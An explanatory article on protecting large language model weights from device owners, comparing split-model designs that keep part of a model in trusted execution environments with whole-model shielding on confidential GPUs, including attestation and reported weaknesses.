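# Can splitting a model between secure and ordinary hardware protect large language models and frontier-scale weights?

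## Secure hardware, split models and what protection means

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A developer sets them by training the model on text. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the answers. Some also run their models on machines that other parties control, such as a customer's server, a rented data centre or a phone. The party in control of the machine, the device owner, can then try to copy the weights. Two defences rely on secure hardware, a part of the processor that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read. A developer can keep a small secret part of the model in secure hardware and run the rest on an ordinary accelerator, the chip (usually a GPU) that does the heavy arithmetic. Alternatively, the developer can put the whole model in secure hardware, which recent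 data-centre GPUs allow.

### Why encryption stops helping once the model runs

A trained model works by multiplying an input by its weights, so anyone who has the weights has nearly everything needed to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, lists only two other things a thief needs. The first is computing power, at an estimated cost of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The second is the architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. The thief does not have to gather training data, develop algorithms or pay for training, for which RAND gives a reported cost of $78 million for GPT-4. The developer cannot monitor how the stolen copy is used or take it back.

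Encryption protects the weights on disk ("at rest") and on the network ("in transit"), but not while the model is running ("in use"). Computing directly on encrypted numbers is possible but too slow for a language model that has to answer promptly, so the software decrypts the weights into ordinary memory before it runs the model. The device owner controls the operating system and can therefore read that memory.

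In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of those, 41% shipped the model with no encryption. The researchers then searched the memory of a sample of the apps that did encrypt while they were running, and recovered readable models from 66% of them, using methods they call unsophisticated. They extracted 18 distinct models, which affected 347 apps because apps share models. The study is old and the models were small, built for jobs like face recognition and reading bank cards, but the weakness doesn't depend on the models' size or age. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for AI on mobile devices, describes the same exposure at the moment of decryption.

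### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor whose memory and computation are isolated from the rest of the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), an industry reference, defines a TEE as providing only "a level of assurance" that outsiders cannot view data in use, alter that data, or alter the code that works on it. Outsiders include the operating system, the administrators and the owner of the infrastructure.

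Most of the data still sits in ordinary memory chips outside the processor. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the processor reads an encrypted block from memory, decrypts it with a key specific to that workload, computes on it in isolation, and encrypts the result before it leaves the processor. No software can read the key, whatever its privileges. The untrusted side is everything outside the TEE that the device owner can read or alter, usually including the accelerator.

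A remote developer cannot rely on isolation alone, because the device owner could run an ordinary program and claim that it was running in a TEE. Attestation lets the developer check that claim. The hardware produces a report that contains a fingerprint of the loaded code, the processor model, the firmware version and a signature made with a key inside the chip. The processor's manufacturer has signed that key. The developer checks the chain of signatures back to the manufacturer, compares the fingerprint with the expected one, and only then releases a secret, which for a model is the key to the encrypted weights. The developer therefore has to trust the manufacturer and the chip, but not the device owner's claim.

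TEEs come in three broad forms. Arm TrustZone, the usual form on phones, sets up a separate system beside the normal one. Intel SGX creates an enclave, a protected region inside a single program, and the programmer has to split the program into trusted and untrusted parts. Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Existing software runs inside it unchanged, but the protected area then contains much more code, which might have flaws.

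Not all secure hardware has built-in remote attestation. ANSSI leaves TrustZone out of its analysis because it lacks this feature, although researchers have built phone systems that add it. ANSSI also notes that manufacturers now restrict the newer extensions to server products. Older consumer PCs may still have SGX.

### How large the weights are, and how small the enclaves

The memory a model needs is the number of weights times the bytes per weight. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a model with 8 billion weights needs 16 GB, one with 70 billion needs 140 GB, and one with 405 billion needs 810 GB. RAND describes frontier models, the most capable of their time, as reaching terabytes.

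Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, list what the different TEEs offer in return:

| TEE | What it isolates | Protected memory | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm TrustZone | A separate system on the device | 16–64 MB | Memory and compute |
| Intel SGX on client machines | Part of one program | About 128 MB | Memory and compute |
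| Intel SGX (version 2) on servers | Part of one program | Gigabytes | Compute |
| Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine | Gigabytes | Mostly compute |

The 70-billion-weight model is over two thousand times too large for the roomiest TrustZone allotment in that table. Even a single piece of a model can be too large. Saini and colleagues calculated the size of one matrix, the last one in the feed-forward part of a layer, for five openly available models:

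| Model | Weights in the whole model | Matrix dimensions | Memory for that one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 8 billion | 14,336 × 4,096 | 224 MB |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 21,504 × 5,376 | 441 MB |
| LLaMA-3 | 70 billion | 28,672 × 8,192 | 896 MB |
| Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | 28,672 × 12,288 | 1.31 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 405 billion | 53,248 × 16,384 | 3.25 GB |

These figures assume four bytes per weight, because the masking schemes in that paper compute with 32-bit integers. At 16 bits per weight, each figure halves, and the matrix from the 8-billion-parameter model takes 112 MB. That is still too much for TrustZone and nearly fills a client SGX enclave. The model has 32 layers, each with three feed-forward matrices of that size.

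On servers, the main constraint is speed rather than memory. A protected virtual machine can have tens of gigabytes or more, enough for many complete models, but a TEE on the main processor lacks the accelerator's speed. Saini and colleagues found that multiplying by that one matrix of the 8-billion-parameter model took more than 70 milliseconds per layer inside an SGX enclave, or over two seconds per token across 32 layers. Their program used a single processor thread, so better software would narrow the gap with a GPU but not close it.

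### Three architectures, followed through one layer

Most language models today are transformers, which are stacks of near-identical layers. Text enters as a list of vectors, one per token, and the numbers that pass from layer to layer are called activations. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the computation inside a layer into three kinds. The first is multiplication by weight matrices, which contain the values the developer wants to keep secret. These are the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention block and the matrices of the feed-forward block. The second is the multiplication of activations by one another, which attention uses to relate each token to the others. It involves no weights but requires a lot of computation for long texts. The third requires little computation and consists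 of normalisation, activation functions, and adding a block's input back to its output.

**Layer partitioning** keeps chosen layers or weights in the TEE and leaves the others unencrypted outside it. Suppose the TEE holds layer 20 of 32. The accelerator computes layers 1 to 19 and passes the activations into the TEE, where the main processor does all three kinds of work for layer 20. The result then goes back to the accelerator for layer 21. The device owner can directly read the weights of the other 31 layers. The owner can also read the activations entering and leaving layer 20, unless the system disguises them.

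Designers have disagreed about which part of a model to hide. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, reviewed the literature and found systems that shield the last layers, the first layers, randomly chosen middle layers, or the individual weights with the largest values. The configurations they tested shielded, respectively, one final classification layer, the first four layers, 20% of the layers and 1% of the weights.

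**Masked offloading** disguises the weights or activations, then sends every large multiplication to the accelerator. In the scheme that Zhou and colleagues formalise, the TEE releases W̃, a disguised version of a weight matrix W. The accelerator multiplies the activations X by W̃ and returns XW̃, which the TEE corrects to XW. The TEE also does the steps that need little computation, then sends out the next activations for the next matrix, so a single layer can need several trips between the TEE and the accelerator.

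The correction must take little computation. Adding a matrix R of random numbers to W hides W well, but the TEE must then subtract XR from the result, and computing XR takes as much work as computing XW, so using the accelerator saves nothing. Designers therefore use disguises with more structure. They shuffle the columns of W, multiply each column by a secret number, or add noise of a restricted form. For m tokens and a square matrix with n columns, the full product takes about mn² multiplications, while undoing a column scaling takes mn divisions, which is roughly a four-thousandth of the work at n = 4,096.

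Some systems reduce the number of trips between the TEE and the accelerator. Saini and colleagues trace one of them, TransLinkGuard, through a Llama layer. The developer shuffles the weight matrices before shipping them, and the activations arrive from the previous layer in a matching shuffled order, so the two shuffles cancel and the attention block runs entirely on the accelerator. The TEE intervenes once, before the last feed-forward matrix. It adds a random vector m to the activations, applies a second secret shuffle and returns them to the accelerator. The accelerator multiplies them by the matrix, and the TEE then subtracts m times that matrix to remove the effect of m.

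A system can also mask activations without hiding weights. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) traces this family of designs to a system called Slalom. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, Slalom sends the masked activations X + R to the accelerator and subtracts a precomputed RW inside the TEE. The accelerator still works with the weights W in plain form. Slalom protects the user's data and checks the accelerator's arithmetic. Later designers adapted the idea to keep weights secret.

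**Whole-model shielding** keeps all weights, and all computation on them, inside secure hardware. Once the encrypted weights have arrived and attestation has succeeded, the developer releases the key and the hardware decrypts the weights internally. The activations pass through every layer without being readable on the untrusted side, and only the finished answer leaves. The secure hardware can be a TEE on the main processor alone, or a protected virtual machine joined to a confidential GPU, which isolates its own memory from the host.

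Huang and colleagues call these three designs partitioned execution, obfuscated offloading and monolithic execution. Many papers use "TEE-shielded partition" for both designs that split the work.

### The black-box baseline

Researchers usually define the goal of splitting a model by comparing two kinds of attacker, and hardly any of them claim that a split model leaks nothing. An attacker with "white-box" access has full access to the weights and internal workings, while one with "black-box" access can only send inputs and look at outputs. Zhang and colleagues define success as leaving a white-box attacker no better off than a black-box one. They treat the result for a fully shielded model, called the black-box baseline, as the best that any partition could achieve.

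To measure it, researchers play the attacker. They take whatever the defence exposes, add public models and a limited number of queries, and train a surrogate model, a copy meant to do the same job. Zhou and colleagues put the winning condition this way: the attacker succeeds if

accuracy(surrogate) ≥ accuracy(original) − δ,

where δ is the shortfall one is willing to tolerate. The attacker need not recover a single weight exactly. A defence passes if the surrogate comes out no better than one built without the exposed material. There is real room between the two ends of the scale: in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, on image classifiers, an attacker with every weight in plain view built surrogates 4.24 times as accurate as the black-box attacker's.

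The score depends on the attacker's budget, which these studies usually set at less than 1% of the original training data, and on what the model reveals in normal use. Zhang and colleagues assume that the device owner receives only a label, such as "cat", with no confidence score. They checked 24 popular Android apps, and all of them worked that way. That assumption is sensible for an image classifier, but a language model returns whole passages of text, and each passage gives someone training an imitation far more information than a label would.

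A defence can match the baseline perfectly and still let a customer copy the model by collecting its answers over time and training a rival model on them. Whole-model shielding has the same gap, since it is itself the baseline. Zhang and colleagues state that they do not try to stop leakage through the TEE's outputs. *SpliTEE* (2026), which is designed to hide users' prompts from the company that runs the model, also puts theft through prompts and responses out of scope. The partition studies also assume that the TEE works as advertised, and they set aside attacks that infer secrets from its timing, power use or memory traffic.

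### Two kinds of valuable weights

Most of this research tries to protect a private fine-tune. A company downloads a public model, trains it further on its own data, and wants to keep the result private. The attacker, who owns the device, can download the same starting model. Liu and colleagues note that fine-tuning often changes the weights so little that corresponding columns in the two models still point in similar directions. The attacker therefore starts with an approximation of every secret matrix, and the defence has to hide the difference. Layers that the company left unchanged don't need to be hidden, because anyone can already download them.

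A frontier model that a developer trained from scratch and never released has no public counterpart. Every exposed layer therefore gives the device owner something new, but the device owner also has no reference copy to compare with the disguised weights. The owner of a fine-tuned model mostly risks losing a commercial advantage. RAND says the loss of frontier weights could also harm national security, and it counts among the threats high-priority operations by nation-states, which are much stronger attackers than a curious phone owner.

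## The case for splitting the model

Researchers split models because most phones and ordinary computers have no confidential GPU, and their owners have little reason to buy one to protect somebody else's model. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU with a confidential mode, with the GeForce RTX 4090, a consumer card without one. In June 2024 the H100 cost about $30,000 and the RTX 4090 less than $2,000.

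Those prices are now two and a half years old, and Zhou and colleagues note that Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs also support confidential computing. The feature is still mostly confined to data centres. *CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes secure GPUs as an early-stage technology that needs high-end hardware, and presents a system designed for phones and PCs, where the TEE is part of the main processor. The price gap matters most for models small enough to run on a consumer card. A company whose model needs a data-centre GPU anyway doesn't pay the difference for security alone.

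### Why developers accept the risk

A developer could avoid the problem by keeping the model on its own servers, but customers have reasons to want it locally. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers on models that run on users' devices. Hospitals and banks often face rules against sending data to outside servers, and a local model also answers faster and uses less bandwidth. Half of the defences in the review address theft of intellectual property. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly from Microsoft, adds a financial motive for developers. Their cloud computing bills grow with demand, and cheaper hardware elsewhere could do much of the work.

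According to most of these papers, putting the whole model in the processor's TEE would make it up to 50 times slower. At that rate, a model that normally writes 20 tokens a second would take 2.5 seconds per token. Zhang and colleagues take the figure from the 2018 paper on Slalom, so it predates today's language models. Xiong, Sun and colleagues report a 112-fold slowdown in *LoRO*, a later design for language models. They attribute much of the delay to memory, because the processor has to keep moving pieces of the model in and out of the protected area when the whole model doesn't fit.

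Cryptography can in principle scramble a program so that people can run it but not read it, but this is impractical even for very simple programs. Refael and colleagues cite an estimate that scrambling a logical AND of 32 bits, one of the simplest possible functions, takes 23.5 minutes and produces an 11.6 GB program that takes 77 seconds to run.

In *TEESlice*, Li and colleagues compare splitting a model to ordinary software practice, where programmers often keep a program's cryptographic keys in a TEE and leave the rest of the code outside. This approach works for a model only if some small part of the model acts like a key, so that the rest is nearly useless without it.

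The defence can also succeed without making theft impossible. Refael and colleagues suggest calling an attack efficient only if it takes far less computation than training the model from scratch. By that standard, a split succeeds if reconstructing the missing part takes about as much computation as training. This is hard to achieve for a frontier model, where even an expensive reconstruction could be worthwhile for the thief. It is much easier for a private fine-tune, where reconstruction only has to be about as hard as gathering the data and repeating the fine-tuning.

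### Five ways to choose the secret part

Zhang and colleagues examined 15 systems and excluded five. Three of those couldn't protect weights, one needed two TEEs, and one made the model much less accurate. The other ten fall into five families, according to what they keep in the TEE.

DarkneTZ keeps the deepest layers, the ones nearest the output, in secure hardware, mainly to protect the training data. These layers are the most closely fitted to the examples the model learned from, so they help an attacker guess whether a particular record was among those examples.

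Serdab keeps the shallow layers, those nearest the input, in secure hardware. In an image network, the output of these layers still resembles the original picture, so hiding that output protects the user's data. A separate reason to try this on language models is that shallow layers are often more crucial in transformers, according to Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) in *TransLinkGuard*. Refael and colleagues skipped runs of one to seven consecutive layers in three language models and found that skipping early layers did the most damage.

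A third system, which Zhang and colleagues call Magnitude, uses the secure hardware for the weights with the largest absolute values, wherever they are in the model, because large weights tend to change the output most. The accelerator uses the remaining weights in each layer.

SOTER picks intermediate layers at random and keeps them in the TEE. It multiplies the weights of the other layers by a secret number μ before releasing them, so the accelerator returns μ times the right answer and the TEE multiplies by 1/μ to recover it. This scaling takes almost no computation and hides the true size of the exposed weights, but it leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

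ShadowNet splits the model by type of operation instead of by position. The non-linear steps, such as the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, take little compute and stay in the TEE. The accelerator does all the heavy multiplications with disguised weights. Because these multiplications are linear, the TEE can apply a simple disguise beforehand and remove its effect from the result.

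The first two families grew out of efforts to protect data, and a layer that reveals a lot about the data may still be easy for a thief to replace. Speed is also an obstacle. Li, Xie and colleagues calculated that a single transformer layer of LLaMA2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, accounts for about 3% of the model's operations. If the TEE is 50 times slower than the accelerator, that one layer takes one and a half times as long as the whole model on the accelerator. A slow TEE can therefore hold only a few layers, and the device owner can copy the rest and retrain the missing ones. This argument led designers of systems for language models towards ShadowNet's approach, in which every large matrix is disguised before it leaves the TEE.

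### Mask, offload, restore

Saini and colleagues describe a three-step pattern that most of the newer systems share. Let *a* be the activations entering a layer, written as a row of numbers, and W the weight matrix. The pattern lets the TEE obtain *a*W without doing the multiplication itself.

1. Mask: the TEE picks a row of random numbers *m* and sends *a* + *m* to the accelerator.
2. Offload: the accelerator returns (*a* + *m*)W, which equals *a*W + *m*W.
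3. Restore: the TEE subtracts *m*W, which leaves *a*W.

Like Slalom's mask, this one hides only the activations, but keeping the weights secret also depends on it. Someone who can see both the inputs and outputs of a secret matrix can find its entries by solving linear equations. A matrix with 4,096 rows takes 4,096 independent input-output pairs, which a chatbot produces in an afternoon.

The mask hides *a* completely only if the arithmetic wraps around like a clock. The system therefore converts all values to whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. Refael and colleagues prove that if *m* is uniformly random over the possible remainders, *a* + *m* is also uniformly random and independent of *a*.

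Computing *m*W takes as much work as computing *a*W, so designers compute it in advance, either on the developer's servers or in the TEE while the device is idle. A fresh mask for every token would then require a lot of storage. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, *m*W for the last feed-forward matrix in each layer is a row of 4,096 numbers. At four bytes each, over 32 layers, this is about half a megabyte per token, which would fill a 64 MB TrustZone allotment in fewer than 130 tokens. Practical systems therefore store a small set of masks and combine them in new ways, a shortcut that Saini and colleagues later exploited.

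Hiding the weights takes a second disguise, such as shuffling and scaling the columns of W. If Π is the matrix that performs the shuffle and D is a matrix with the secret multipliers on its diagonal, the accelerator receives

W̃ = WΠD,

and the TEE recovers the right answer from the product by undoing the two steps in reverse order:

*a*W = (*a*W̃)D⁻¹Π⁻¹.

A small example combines both disguises. Suppose the activations are *a* = (2, 1) and the secret matrix has two rows and three columns:

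| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

The correct output is (2×1 + 1×3, 2×4 + 1×0, 2×2 + 1×5) = (5, 8, 9).

The developer puts the columns in the order 3, 1, 2 and multiplies them by 2, 3 and 5. The accelerator receives this matrix:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| Row 2 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

The TEE picks the mask *m* = (3, 4) and sends *a* + *m* = (5, 5). The accelerator multiplies this by the disguised matrix and returns (70, 60, 100). The TEE has already multiplied the mask by the same matrix to get (52, 45, 60), which it subtracts from the result, leaving (18, 15, 40). Dividing by 2, 3 and 5 gives (9, 5, 8). These are the outputs for columns 3, 1 and 2, so the TEE restores the original order to get (5, 8, 9).

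Three columns can be ordered in only six ways, but 4,096 columns can be ordered in 4,096 factorial ways, a number more than 13,000 digits long. Both *TransLinkGuard* and *CoreGuard* cite this count as evidence that nobody can guess the shuffle. It rules out blind guessing, but an attacker with other information, such as a public model with similar columns, doesn't have to rely on that.

### TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard

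TransLinkGuard relies on shuffles that cancel inside a layer. If π is a shuffle and πᵀ its reverse, the developer replaces the query matrix W_q with πᵀW_q, and activations that arrive as *x*π give

*x*ππᵀW_q = *x*W_q.

Each transformer layer has its own secret shuffle, so the TEE has to convert the activations from one order to the next at every layer. It also has to store the shuffles, the masks and the masks' precomputed effects. A shuffle of length 4,096 takes only 8 KB at two bytes per position.

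CoreGuard cuts the number of trips further by using the same shuffle throughout. It also shuffles the columns of the matrices that produce each layer's output, so the activations leave one layer in the order the next one expects. The TEE has to put them in that order only once per pass, at the model's midpoint, where the locked layers begin. The layers before that stay in plain form. Li, Luo and colleagues chose the midpoint because a thief can replace one locked layer at either end with a little training, but has to rebuild at least half of the model if the lock is in the middle. The TEE holds much less than in TransLinkGuard, but anyone who recovers the one shuffle can unlock every protected layer.

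The two papers also assume different attackers. TransLinkGuard assumes an attacker who wants to copy a model's skill at one task and has less than 1% of the training data. CoreGuard assumes an attacker who wants to use the model's general abilities as a base for a new task and may have all the data for that task.

### TSQP and LoRO

TSQP is designed for quantized networks, which store weights as low-precision numbers to save memory and time. Zhou and colleagues show that its disguise belongs to a family built from shuffling, scaling and simple additive masks on the weights, so its TEE has to hold the matching keys. TSQP also checks that the accelerator has done its arithmetic correctly, which secrecy alone doesn't guarantee. According to Saini and colleagues, the TEE stores a few test inputs (ten in their example) with their correct outputs. For each check, it mixes the test inputs in random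 proportions and hides the mixture among the real activations. Because the operation is linear, the correct answer is the same mixture of the stored outputs. If the accelerator returns anything else, the TEE stops. SOTER uses the same check.

LoRO changes every weight. Xiong and colleagues had found that shuffling, scaling and masks on scattered weights leave statistical traces, and they wanted a mask that covers the whole matrix. A full matrix of random numbers would be too slow to remove, and for a model with 7 billion weights the masks would occupy several gigabytes, far more than the TEE on a phone or PC can hold. LoRO builds its mask from two thin matrices A and B, each with *n* rows and only *r* columns:

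W̃ = W + ABᵀ, and *a*W = *a*W̃ − (*a*A)Bᵀ.

The TEE multiplies by A first and then by Bᵀ, so it never handles a full-sized matrix. With *n* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, for example, this takes about 131,000 multiplications per token, compared with 16.8 million for the full product. LoRO also reuses a few thin matrices across all layers, which reduces the protected memory it needs to tens of megabytes. The mask changes every entry, but it isn't fully random, since all of its columns are combinations of the same *r* columns. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes ArrowCloak, another attempt to repair the earlier disguises.

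### SLIP

SLIP goes back to the idea of a small decisive part, but looks for it inside each matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, ranked by size, which mathematicians call its singular value decomposition:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The numbers σ shrink quickly in the important layers of the language models that Refael and colleagues examined. SLIP gives the first *k* pieces of selected matrices to a trusted machine, which can be a cloud server or a TEE, and gives the rest, undisguised, to the device. During use, the trusted machine sends masked activations to the device, removes the mask's effect from the result, adds the contribution of its *k* pieces and applies the activation function. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and *k* = 10, the trusted machine does about half a per cent of the multiplications. It can't keep only one piece, because the device owner could then work out that piece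 from a small number of queries.

Refael and colleagues tested the idea on LLaMA2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small by removing pieces from one type of matrix in one layer at a time. For some matrix types, removing fewer than ten pieces raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from about 10 into the thousands. This shows that the model depends on those pieces, but not that a thief would be unable to train replacements.

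SLIP comes with a proof that a device that follows the protocol learns nothing extra from the messages exchanged. The proof assumes that the weights given to the device are of no real help to a thief, which Refael and colleagues present as a hypothesis with some evidence. *SLIP-SEC* (2025) extends the proofs to devices that deviate from the protocol. Refael and colleagues also disagree with the other designers about hardware, calling TransLinkGuard vulnerable to hardware attacks and TEEs too expensive for consumer devices. However, if a cloud server takes the trusted role, the model stops working when the connection drops.

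### What the designers claimed

The following figures for four of these systems come from their designers. Theft accuracy is the average accuracy of the attacker's copy divided by that of a copy made under the black-box baseline, so the target is 1.00.

| Design | Theft accuracy with the defence | Comparison | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransLinkGuard | 1.01 | 2.50 with no defence | Under 0.1% of operations in the TEE |
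| CoreGuard | 1.17 | 9.58 with no defence | Under 0.002% of operations in the TEE; 5 transfers per token |
| LoRO | 0.94 | At least 3.37 with earlier defences | 1.49 times the normal response time |
| SLIP | No ratio; fine-tuning failed to restore Phi-2 when the device did 92–97.5% of the work | Recovery became easier as the device's share grew | 1.5% of operations in the cloud |

The ratios are hard to compare across rows. The TransLinkGuard tests include tasks with only two possible answers, on which even the black-box attacker often scored around 70%, which keeps the undefended model's ratio low. CoreGuard's average comes from harder tasks. On a set of school mathematics problems, an attacker with all of LLaMA3-8B's weights scored 53%, while one facing CoreGuard scored 6% and the black-box attacker scored 4%. In both papers the black-box attacker knows only the model's architecture. An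 attacker who also has the public starting model would be harder to defend against.

Overhead is just as hard to compare. LoRO's figure comes from experiments on Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone, while TransLinkGuard's is a count of operations that excludes timing and data movement. Li, Luo and colleagues later estimated that TransLinkGuard makes 155 transfers and moves about 640 MB to generate one token with LLaMA3-8B. Their estimates for ShadowNet were 448 transfers and 1.3 GB, or about 1.3 seconds per token at TrustZone's speed, and for CoreGuard about 20 MB. These estimates assume that the system sends the activations for all 128 tokens of the text each time it generates a new one. Software that stores its earlier results would send only the newest token's activations, which would cut the data by more than 99% but leave the number of transfers unchanged. Wang, Guan and colleagues, in *SLIM*,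 a newer design, say that earlier schemes with security guarantees are slow because they call on the TEE so often, and that the fast ones are insecure.

SLIP's overhead figures come from a simulation of a simplified Llama 2 with only feed-forward layers, a third of them split. The device needed 150 milliseconds, the network 71 and the cloud less than one. These figures exclude preparing the masks, which Refael and colleagues call expensive. For each new mask, the trusted side must do the same multiplication that it later hands to the device. With a third of the layers split, this is roughly a third of the model's total work, done in advance. A developer with idle servers at night might accept that, but it cancels much of the savings that motivated moving the model off the cloud.

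## The case for shielding the whole model

Every split design rests on a judgement about what a thief can do with the part outside the TEE. The designer chooses which layers to shield, or how to disguise the exposed part, and tests that choice against the attacks known at the time. A better attack can overturn the judgement after the model has shipped. Shielding the whole model avoids this risk because, if all the weights stay inside secure hardware, the device owner has only an encrypted file and the model's answers, which is the black-box baseline by definition. Two engineering problems remain: the hardware has to keep its contents isolated, and the developer has to make sure the decryption key reaches only hardware that does.

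A confidential GPU also runs the model's original weights in their original format, without masks. NVIDIA aims for existing GPU programs to run without changes, but its August 2025 release notes list dozens of programming functions that don't work in the protected mode (NVIDIA, 2025).

NVIDIA makes the commercial argument in a reference architecture for model vendors, which compares three ways to supply a model. Selling access over the internet protects the developer's weights, and handing over open weights protects the customer's data. Confidential computing is meant to protect both, because the model runs on the customer's premises but the customer can't read the weights. NVIDIA sells the hardware and assumes in this comparison that its protections work.

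### Two protected areas and the link between them

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how NVIDIA's confidential GPU system works by intercepting the traffic between its software and an H100. The GPU needs a virtual machine on the main processor, protected by Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. That virtual machine runs the serving software, which takes prompts and returns answers, and the driver, which controls the GPU.

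The processor and the GPU communicate over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on devices. The device owner controls that connection and can record the data sent over it. The processor also stops every device, including the GPU, from reading the virtual machine's private memory. The driver therefore encrypts the data it sends and puts it in a shared area called a bounce buffer, where the GPU can read it.

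Most of the GPU's memory becomes a protected region that the host machine can't read. Once a compute engine has accessed this region, it can no longer access memory outside it. Copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it on the way.

### From power-on to loaded weights

Suppose a developer supplies a model with 70 billion weights (140 GB at 16 bits each) to a hospital that runs its own servers. The hospital is the device owner. The process goes roughly as follows.

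1. The hospital's administrator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU starts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. According to a post in which NVIDIA introduced the H100's confidential mode, the firmware erases the GPU's memory and sets up a hardware firewall before it opens the PCIe connection.
2. The administrator starts the virtual machine that the developer has prepared. The main processor encrypts its memory and records a fingerprint of the software.
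3. The driver inside the virtual machine opens an encrypted session with the GPU. The two sides use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a method for agreeing on a secret over a line that others can read. From that secret they derive separate keys for different jobs and directions, 44 in all on the H100 that Gu and colleagues studied.
4. The main processor signs a report on the virtual machine, and the GPU signs a report on itself.
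5. A program in the virtual machine sends both reports to a key server outside the hospital's control, which has them checked.
6. If the reports pass, the key server sends the key for the weights to the virtual machine through an encrypted channel.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory. The driver encrypts them again with a session key and puts them in the bounce buffer. The GPU copies them in, decrypts them and stores them in its protected region.

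The hospital carries out the first two steps and could cheat by leaving confidential mode off or starting a different virtual machine, but then the reports would be wrong and the key would never arrive. When the virtual machine shuts down, a reset destroys the session keys and erases the GPU's memory.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall as a hostile administrator would. They made about 4.2 million reads across the 16 MB address range that exposes the GPU's control registers. Turning on confidential mode cut the share of reads that returned non-zero values from 7.94% to 0.02%. NVIDIA publishes no description of most of the 1,042 fields that remained readable, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them matter.

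### Checking both chips before releasing the key

The key server needs evidence about both chips, which is called composite attestation. A genuine GPU in confidential mode would pass its own check even if the hospital had attached it to a virtual machine running the hospital's software. The driver in that virtual machine would hold the session keys and could copy out whatever it loaded. Conversely, the developer's virtual machine could pass its check while connected to an ordinary GPU whose memory the hospital can read.

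The GPU's report depends on a secret that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce the key that signs the report, so different firmware produces a different key. The report has room for 64 measurements of firmware and settings. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA, checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and firmware. The verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a tampered driver could supply a false one.

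Attestation can reject genuine chips as well as counterfeit ones. NVIDIA's GPUs have a developer mode that keeps the encryption but turns on performance counters, which can reveal what a program is doing. According to NVIDIA's release notes, a GPU started in this mode fails attestation.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* divides the key server's work among several services. A key broker receives the evidence and forwards it to an attestation service, which holds the developer's policy and the approved measurements. The attestation service can pass the GPU's part of the evidence to NVIDIA's verification service and the processor's part to Intel's. If everything matches, the broker issues a token, which the virtual machine exchanges for the key. This normally happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests, as NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted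 AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* points out.

The customer can use the same evidence. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a scheme in which the developer ships the weights in an encrypted container image, a standard format for packaging software. The developer checks the hardware before releasing the key, and the customer checks that the approved model and serving program are running before sending private data. Without the second check, a hospital would have to trust its patients' records to a program it can't inspect.

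### Which links are encrypted

The protection varies by link and differs between NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and its newer Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200.

| Link | What crosses it | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main processor to its memory | The virtual machine's programs and data | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| PCIe, bulk copies | Weights, prompts, results | Encrypted | Encrypted |
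| PCIe, command channel | Instructions to the GPU | Contents encrypted, some bookkeeping readable | Encrypted |
| NVLink, between GPUs | Activations and partial results | Not encrypted in eight-GPU mode | Encrypted |
| GPU to its on-package memory | Weights and activations in use | Isolated, not encrypted | Isolated, with no clear statement of encryption |

The PCIe encryption also detects tampering. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain that each message carries an authentication tag, which the receiver recalculates, and that both ends count the messages. If someone records a valid message and sends it again, the counts no longer match and decryption fails.

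Gu and colleagues found gaps in this protection on the H100. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands but leaves the queue headers readable in shared memory. An attacker on the host can monitor activity through these headers, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands by changing the pointers. Response times also distinguished 4,096-byte transfers from much smaller ones. The researchers found no leak of weights, but they couldn't fully check the path that weights take because NVIDIA's CUDA software handles those transfers and is closed source. They saw the software request the right encryption keys and inferred the rest of the process from that.

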